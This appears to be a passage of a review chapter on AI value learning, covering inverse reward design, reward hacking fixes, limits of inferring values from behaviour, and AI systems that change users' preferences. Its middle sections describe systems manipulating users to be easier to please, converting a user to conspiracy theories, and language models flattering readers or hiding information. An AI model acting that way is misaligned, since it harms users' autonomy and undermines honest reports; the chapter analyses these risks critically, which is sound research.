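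The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that optimized the proxy reward as written. Both did worse when a classifier labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mislabel lava as the target. The experiments had no human participants. The researchers drew the proxy at random in the simpler versions and chose it themselves in the others. The results therefore show that the inference can help a robot avoid lava, but not that real designers make the kind of mistakes the likelihood assumes.

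A system can ask the user about whatever it is unsure of instead of avoiding it. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a flight-booking agent whose user would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts its reward function until it picks a non-stop flight for $7, without noticing that she has left out her dislike of overnight flights. The system then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book an overnight flight for $6 and one that would book a daytime flight for $8. Neither flight is the one she wants, but her answer shows that she minds flying overnight. In simulations, as few as five such questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did.

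The canteen could likewise ask the student about lab-grown meat before serving it. But the simulated users in these tests answered from a true reward function, whereas the student may have to form her preference when asked. The experiments on choice suggest that her answer could then also shape what she prefers.

Other work combines evidence from several sources. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the system treats them all as evidence about a single true reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025) starts with a hand-written proxy and uses people's comparisons to learn a correction to it. Because a few corrections are often enough, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from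 scratch.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the caution but makes no inference about the designer. It trains a system to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that correlates with the proxy to a given degree. Somebody has to specify that degree in advance. The method also depends on well-chosen features, and the paper calls designing meaningful features an unresolved challenge.

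### What the context reveals

Inverse reward design starts from the idea that a statement of what someone wants is reliable mainly for the situations she had in mind. The old American rule that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height was a kind of proxy for what they wanted, and it worked well as long as nobody could fly. Because the rule was made before flight, it is very little evidence that farmers cared about what happened a mile above their barns. A system that fits a single best utility function to people's choices would still assign a score to flights at that height, without marking the score as a guess.

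But the method accounts only for the designer's surroundings. If the student had told the ordering system a year ago to choose whatever tastes best, inverse reward design would account for what was on the menu then, but not for what she cared about. It assumes that the true weights w are the same in training and afterwards, so it can explain a bad instruction only as an oversight. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as a single unknown function of outcomes.

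A natural extension would be to treat the person's own state as part of the context. If the system knew which choices the student made when suffering was salient to her, it could fit those separately from the rest and recover gaps of 2 and −1. It could also represent both with one set of scores, as Dietrich and List do. But to sort the choices, it would need evidence about what was on her mind when she made them.

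### Features that people simplify

Even when a system has the right list of features, people may not use them the way the system models them. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) studied choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that some people considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others simply counted the features that favoured each patient.

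A model that gives every dependent the same weight would make wrong predictions about the first kind of person. If she chooses a patient with three dependents over one with none 88 per cent of the time, the model would infer a gap of 2, or two-thirds of a point per dependent. It would then predict that she chooses a patient with three dependents over a patient with one 79 per cent of the time, although she regards the two as equal.

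Cousins and colleagues therefore divide a decision into two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or reducing it to yes or no, and then combines the results, often by a rule such as the comparison model. Their system learns the editing rules from each person's choices, and it predicted choices about kidneys at least as accurately as earlier models.

A feature that someone edits out resembles one that lacks salience, so this approach could represent the student before and after her change. It would still have to learn new editing rules after the change, and it can only edit features that somebody has already listed. The list would not have included "grown in a tank" before anyone told the student about meat produced that way.

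### Values or mistakes?

The comparison model allows only for random mistakes, which even out over many choices. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, as the three-year-olds did with the trays of treats. An obvious remedy is for the system to infer people's errors along with their values.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot settle both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which stands for all her reasoning, including her biases. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

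p(R) = π

The system sees only π and has to work out the other two. Suppose the student always orders lentils. At least three explanations fit.

| What she values | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|
| Lentils over burgers | Takes what she values most | Lentils |
| Burgers over lentils | Takes what she values least | Lentils |
| Neither more than the other | Orders lentils whatever she values | Lentils |

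These explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would not help to tell them apart. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. So if a system assumes nothing about her rationality, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

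The second and third explanations seem absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A programmer can turn the first explanation into the second by reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner reverse it back. This takes very little code, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

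Some empty explanations are simpler than the truth. One is that the student values doing exactly what she does. Someone who already had her policy could produce this explanation with a few more lines of code. A realistic explanation would also have to describe her biases precisely, which takes a long program. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that realistic ones are more complex.

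"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that a system needs *normative assumptions* to infer people's values from their behaviour. These assumptions say what counts as a value or as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. In practice, a few such assumptions may be enough for a system to infer the rest.

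Evidence about the brain could rule out the second explanation, since nobody is likely to find a mechanism that works out what the student wants and then picks the opposite. But it would not remove the need for normative assumptions. Berridge's experiments, for example, separated wanting from liking but could not establish which matters more.

### Matching concepts first

A system can also misjudge a person's values because its concepts differ from theirs. If a driver thinks only about the car she is overtaking and hits another, an observer who assumes she had both in mind would conclude that she did not care about hitting the second. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) cites work suggesting that a system may have to model people's concepts before it can infer their values from their behavior.

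One study concerns *representational alignment*, the extent to which two minds or machines agree about how similar things are to one another. In its example, a robot assistant steals some candy and receives a penalty. It should then avoid other acts that people consider harmful, without having to try each one. Whether it does depends on which acts it treats as similar to stealing candy.

In the simplest case, the robot has received scores y₁ and y₂ for two acts and has to estimate the score of a third:

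estimate = c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here d is the similarity between the two known acts, and c is the similarity of the new act to each of them. Suppose the robot received a reward of −1 for stealing candy and −1 for stealing a pen, and d is 0.6. If the robot, like its owner, considers stealing a bicycle very similar to these acts (c = 0.8), it estimates −1 for the bicycle. If it sets c to 0.2, perhaps because a bicycle is large and has wheels, it estimates −0.25 and is more likely to steal one. Wynn and colleagues show that errors in c do more harm than equally large errors in d.

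In the experiments, agents repeatedly chose from ten of 50 actions and received rewards based on moral scores. Agents learned faster and did fewer harmful things while learning if their similarity judgments were closer to people's. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. In the first simulation, the researchers calculated the correct similarities from the moral scores themselves, so the best-aligned agents started with much of the information they were supposed to learn. Human similarity ratings are a fairer test, though people may also consider how wrong two acts are when judging their similarity.

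If people's concepts change, a system that learns their values would have to keep updating its version of those concepts. In a study by Levari and colleagues, students reviewing research proposals for an imaginary ethics committee widened their concept of "unethical" within 240 proposals. A system that had copied the concept at the start would have begun to disagree with the students about ambiguous proposals, even if they cared about research participants as much as before.

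### Values with names

The methods so far produce scores without explaining which values lie behind them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values. For each one, their system learns a *grounding*, which measures how well an action serves that value in a given situation. It also learns how much weight each person gives to each value. A person's total reward is the weighted sum:

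R(s, a) = Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ(s, a)

where Rᵢ(s, a) is the grounding of value i for action a in situation s, and wᵢ is the person's weight for that value.

This separation would be useful when someone's values change. If the student comes to care more about animals, the system only has to raise one weight and can keep what it has learned about which dishes cause suffering. It could also show her the change it has inferred, so that she could correct it.

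Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes in a road network based on Shanghai's. In the second, values that tended to go together made the weights harder to learn. If the quickest route were always the cheapest, we couldn't tell from a driver's choices whether she cared about time or money. The student's orders were ambiguous in the same way while all meat came from killed animals.

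The system cannot learn a value that is missing from the list. It also assumes that people act mainly on their values, which fits simulated drivers better than it fits Byrnes's smoker.

### A map of concepts and feelings

Sotala proposes a value learner that would model what underlies people's choices. It would first learn what a particular person finds rewarding, which might include food, company or being good at something. It would use this to map her concepts and the feeling attached to each, and then rank outcomes by combining these feelings much as her brain does. If it was unsure about an outcome, it would estimate how rewarding she would find life in those circumstances, and so how she would come to feel about them.

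We could use such a map to answer questions that a record of choices leaves open. Suppose the student scores meat 3 and lentils 1 for taste, but refuses ordinary meat because of a bad feeling worth −3. If that feeling belongs to her concept of suffering, meat from a tank scores 3 and she should be glad to eat it. If it belongs to her concept of flesh, tank meat scores 0, less than lentils, and she should refuse it.

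People's feelings often conflict, so the map might not give a consistent ranking. Sotala suggests that the system could predict how a person would resolve a conflict by simulating a process Haidt describes, in which she considers each side in turn until one feels right. The outcome might depend on which dilemma she considered first. The system would also check its plans against her present values, so it could not rewrite her brain to make her easier to satisfy unless she approved.

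Sotala contrasts this design with a 2015 proposal by Eren Sezener, in which the system searches all possible programs for the reward function behind a person's actions and favours the simplest. Sotala doubted that simplicity would narrow the search enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann's later result supports that doubt.

Nobody yet has the methods needed to build the map and keep it up to date. Building it would require a way to measure feelings about concepts that people cannot easily put into words. It would also require a rule for combining those feelings, since averaging them can fail, as it did for the doctor who hates malaria. Keeping the map up to date would require predicting which feelings will outlast the rewards that produced them. Sotala adds that the framework does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as addicts do. He suggests adding separate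 mental systems for short-term and long-term reward to the framework.

The design depends on a normative assumption too, namely Sotala's choice to count liking rather than wanting.

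## Learning from a person whose values change

A value learner can change the values it is trying to learn. The canteen's ordering system chooses which dishes to show the student first and how to describe them, and over a year this may affect what she cares about. If it does, the system's designers have to decide whether it should serve the values she had when she signed up or the ones she has now. They also have to ask why her values changed, because a system that gets more reward from a contented user has an incentive to make her easier to please.

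### When the system can change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this problem. In the standard model, called a Markov decision process, the system takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers everything that affects how she would score the step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the world. The probability that it leads to s′ and θ′ is

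T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same step can have several scores. In the standard model, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, but here designers must also choose which state's reward function to use. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

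Suppose the student now avoids meat. In the first step, the ordering system either leaves her views alone or shows her reassuring stories about farms. In the second, it serves lunch. If it leaves her views alone, she gives the outcome a 6. If it shows her the stories, she stops worrying about animals and enjoys a burger. That outcome scores 4 under her original reward function and 9 under her new one.

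| Who judges | Leave her alone | Show the stories | Policy that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student as she was at the start | 6 | 4 | Leave her alone |
| The student as she is at the end | 6 | 9 | Show the stories |
| Both must approve | Baseline | The first student objects, since 4 is less than 6 | Leave her alone |

The second row is less fair than it looks. If the system leaves the student alone, her reward function doesn't change, so the 6 comes from her original function and the 9 from her altered one. Comparing them assumes that both use the same scale, as Pettigrew's weighted average of present and future selves does. The rule also leaves out how the altered student would rate being left alone. If she would rate it 10, both versions of her would prefer it, yet the rule would still choose the stories because 9 is more than 6.

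The third row applies a test that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The stories therefore fail if they score lower than doing nothing under the student's original reward function, even if her later self would approve of them.

This veto can also keep a mistake from being corrected. Because θ includes beliefs, the model does not distinguish a student who learns a fact from one who comes to care about something else. If the stories were true and she scored the burger low only because she had false beliefs about the farm, the system still could not correct her under this test.

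### What existing methods reward

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would score this at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who scores it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 points in the first step and regains them in the second, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

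Letting the original person judge everything would protect Bob, but it could harm someone like Charlie, who is using a therapy chatbot and currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If developers learn a reward function from him now, a chatbot that keeps optimising it will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise soon have questioned them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

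Serving a person's original wishes can also lead to a life they later hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to write poetry and keep him writing even after he comes to loathe it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and all eight fail in at least some of their examples.

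| Whose scores count | Similar existing method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time | Rewards the system for making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Language models trained on people's comparisons | Ignores what she wanted before the system changed her |
| The person at the start | Learning a reward function once, then optimising it | Can lock in her old values, or leave her later self miserable |
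| The person she would have become without the system | Some research on recommender systems | Gives up on helping her to change for the better, and can still influence her |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | None | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| The person now, with no regard for later steps | Recommender systems that maximise the next click | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence |
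| One version of her that the designers favour | Correcting her choices for known biases | Requires the designers to pick the right version |
| Every version she could become | None | Often permits only inaction |

The second row covers the usual way of training chatbots. People compare answers after reading them, so a language model can score well by flattering the reader or hiding information, as well as by giving a better answer.

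Making a system plan less far ahead gives it less time to change someone and benefit from the result. A system that looked only one step ahead would be safe for Bob in this respect. However, a short-sighted system will favour clickbait, which gets a click immediately but reduces trust later. A system that plans further ahead may learn to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning.

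The examples are small and invented, and the matches between methods and objectives depend on simplifications. They show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often this happens in real systems. The problems arise even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, so better measurement alone would not solve them.

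Much of the research on aligning AI with human values never addresses changes in those values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from this field and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53 per cent treated them as static. They trace these habits to economic theory, including Becker's, and argue that this theory describes idealised agents rather than real people and cultures. In their view, reducing values to choices between two answers loses the social setting that gives them meaning.

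The 53 per cent figure is shaky because the reviewers agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time. The sample also leans towards methods based on preferences, since Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training with human feedback. Some of these papers may treat values as static only for convenience. This would do little harm in a system that someone uses for an afternoon, because most adults' values change slowly.

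### Preferences about preferences

We cannot distinguish good influence from bad by scores alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a welcome or an unwelcome change, depending on how it came about. The student's 6, 4 and 9 could reflect the influence of a good teacher or a manipulative advertiser.

One way to tell them apart is to consult the student's *meta-preferences*, her preferences about her own preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another. Suppose the student is tired of worrying at every meal and would give 3 points to becoming someone who worries less. The stories are then worth 4 + 3 = 7 to her, more than the 6 for being left alone, so she would no longer veto them. If she would instead hate to become indifferent to animals, the change would lower the stories' value to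 her.

Consulting a person's meta-preferences respects her own view of her life, but a system that can change her preferences can presumably change her meta-preferences too. It could persuade her that worrying is childish, then relieve her of the worry at her request. Meta-preferences can also come from pressure. A boy whose classmates mock his love of poetry may sincerely want to lose it, and it is hard to see why a system should help him. Other people have no clear meta-preference to consult. Callard's music student, for example, cannot yet say what she hopes to value in a symphony.

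### Standards for social roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may not reduce to a single scale. They would therefore limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For other tasks, they think an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards.

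This shifts attention from how satisfied the person ends up to how the system may treat her. A music teacher may try to change what a pupil enjoys because that is part of the job, but a waiter who told diners soothing stories to sell more burgers would be overstepping, however much they enjoyed the burgers. An ordering system that followed a waiter's standards would leave the student's views alone and would not need to compare a 6 with a 9.

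Standards for a role can themselves be bad. For centuries, many societies agreed on duties for wives that few people would defend today, partly because wives had little say in them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a fairer negotiation, but their proposal then depends heavily on how fair that negotiation is. Some AI systems also have no established role whose standards they could borrow. A chatbot that talks to a lonely man every night for years is not quite a friend, a therapist or an assistant, and by the time people agree on standards for it, it may have influenced what they are willing to accept.

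### Which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe a value by what a person attends to when she makes a choice that matters to her. For example, someone deciding whether to tell a friend a painful truth might attend to whether the friend is ready to hear it. Such a description is more specific than the word "honesty", which people with very different habits could all claim to value.

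Klingefjord and his co-authors use a language model to interview people about a difficult question and briefly describe each person's values in terms of what they would attend to. Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one of these values to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. These judgments link the values in what the researchers call a *moral graph*. A value ranks highly if many participants judge that people become wiser by moving to it.

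They tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

The method improves on asking the altered student, because people can judge a change without having gone through it. But a high approval rate shows that people liked the procedure, not that the values they ranked highly are wiser. The stories may also influence the verdicts. A language model could probably write equally convincing accounts of someone growing wiser by giving up meat and by going back to it. Researchers could test for this influence by giving one group stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and a second group stories in which the change is reversed.

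### Recording reasons along with values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) treats this approach as one example of a *thick model of value*. Such a model should distinguish values from addictions and passing tastes, represent norms that people share, and record enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in new situations. Edelman and colleagues want both institutions and AI systems to use thick models. For example, a user may want closer friendships, but a platform that records only her activity will count an evening of compulsive scrolling as a success, and its investors will see only the revenue.

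Like de Font-Reaulx and Sotala, Edelman and colleagues object that preferences leave out people's reasons. Written principles, such as those some developers give to language models, can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues argue that plain text has no structure to ensure that a system applies the principles reliably.

In their view, a good change of values comes from reconsidering what is important and is one the person would still endorse after further deliberation, while a bad one comes from manipulation or outside pressure. If the system had learned that the student avoided meat because animals suffer, it could infer that reassuring but false stories would remove her reason without addressing it. Telling her truthfully about meat grown in a tank would change what she ordered but leave her reason intact.

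Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to repair preferences, including appeals to meta-preferences, for bringing in moral judgments from outside. Their own approach also needs such judgments, since somebody must decide that love is a value and a craving for likes is not. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves speakers free to choose what they say. But people agree far more about grammar than about whether the pursuit of wealth is a genuine value or a result of social pressure. Further deliberation may not resolve such disagreements, because in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, two people with the same starting points could end up with different principles. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

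### Steering the path of preferences

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that *Full-Stack Alignment* provides no mechanism for training or controlling a system. They also think that Carroll and colleagues' test is too cautious, because doing nothing always passes and is often the only option that does. Since AI systems will influence people anyway, they treat the path of a person's preferences as the thing to control.

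Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences, and the system's actions separate from the design of the interface. The system tries to maximise its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole path, within five limits:

| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a set level |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, her dissatisfaction with the path stays below a set level |
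| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a comparison policy would have led them |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open |

Reassuring stories about farms could easily pass the first two limits. They would reduce the conflict between the student's appetite and her conscience, and she would be glad of them afterwards, because reflective endorsement depends on her judgment after the stories have influenced her. Epistemic integrity would rule the stories out if they were false. But if they were true and left out the worst farms, or were only appetising pictures, ruling them out would depend mostly on bounded influence.

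Kanwal and Tran define that limit with a distance, Δ(t), between her expected preferences at time t under the system's policy and under the comparison policy. The comparison might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They require that

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

The first condition is meant to limit the total change, and the second is meant to limit how fast it happens. As written, though, the sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If the system moves a person by 1 unit for a single step, it uses 1 unit of the budget B, but if the change lasts for ten steps, it uses 10. A passing craving would therefore use less of the budget than a lasting love of music. The second condition limits how far the person can be from the comparison path at any step, however slowly she gets there, so it doesn't really measure speed.

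Better formulas could probably fix both problems, but choosing the comparison policy and the limits would still require moral judgment. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, noting that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide if someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because preserving that person's freedom may then require the system to intervene. Their framework is more useful for showing designers which judgments they have to make than for making those judgments.

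### Assistants that hold people to their past

An assistant might also slow the change of a whole society's norms. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a simulated population of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers, V, represents a person's values. The assistant has its own estimate of them, M, and a third list, E, represents the values that would serve her best in current conditions. At each step, her values change by

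random exploration + w_soc × (neighbours' average − V) + α × (M − V) + w_learn × (E − V)

and the assistant updates its estimate:

M_new = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

M is the average of the person's past values, so the term with α pulls her values back towards that average. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that the name is unusual and that α measures the assistant's influence. The learning rate λ sets how quickly the assistant catches up with her changing values.

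For one person and her assistant, if E moves at a constant speed v, her values end up behind it by

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w_learn)

With v at 0.002 per step and the paper's default rates (λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05), she would lag by 0.04 without the assistant's influence. The lag doubles to 0.08 when α is 0.1 and rises to 0.24 when α is 0.5. An assistant that learned faster would do less harm because its model of her would be less out of date.

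People in the model stop using an assistant if its picture of them is wrong, but this offers little protection when the person and the assistant are both out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this situation a *trust trap*. In one simulation, after conditions changed suddenly, people with an α of 0.1 soon adapted, while those with an α of 0.5 remained far from the new optimum and kept using their assistants.

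Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the change. With the default rates, the equations for one person and her assistant imply that about 6 per cent of the gap would remain by then in the first group and 37 per cent in the second. Both gaps would keep shrinking if conditions stayed the same, so in this case the assistants delay adaptation but don't prevent it.

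The delay grows if people's values also shape the conditions they live in, for instance through laws and institutions. Let κ measure how strongly institutions follow the average person. Norms then change at a speed of

v / (1 + (κ / w_learn) × (1 + α / λ))

where v is now the speed at which outside forces such as technology would move them. If κ equals w_learn, norms move at half that speed without the assistants' influence, a third of it when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5. People hold their institutions back, and the institutions then give people less reason to change.

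These results depend heavily on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their own past. There is good evidence that AI systems can influence people, but not that they usually do so in this direction. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system moved people away from their earlier views, weakening their belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average for at least two months. The simulation also gives everyone an assistant and leaves out births and deaths. If societies change mainly because younger generations replace older ones, as much of the survey evidence suggests, how assistants affect teenagers may matter more than how much they slow change in adults.

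As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence when the person's values are far from E and restores it once they are close again. This works well in their simulations, especially if the assistant also learns faster during the change. But the assistant would need to know which values would serve her best, or have a proxy for them, and the model counts any movement towards E as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that holding people to their earlier values might then protect them. If a government began to persecute a minority and her neighbours became less tolerant, a tolerant woman would count as badly adapted in the model, and her assistant would stop reinforcing her tolerance.
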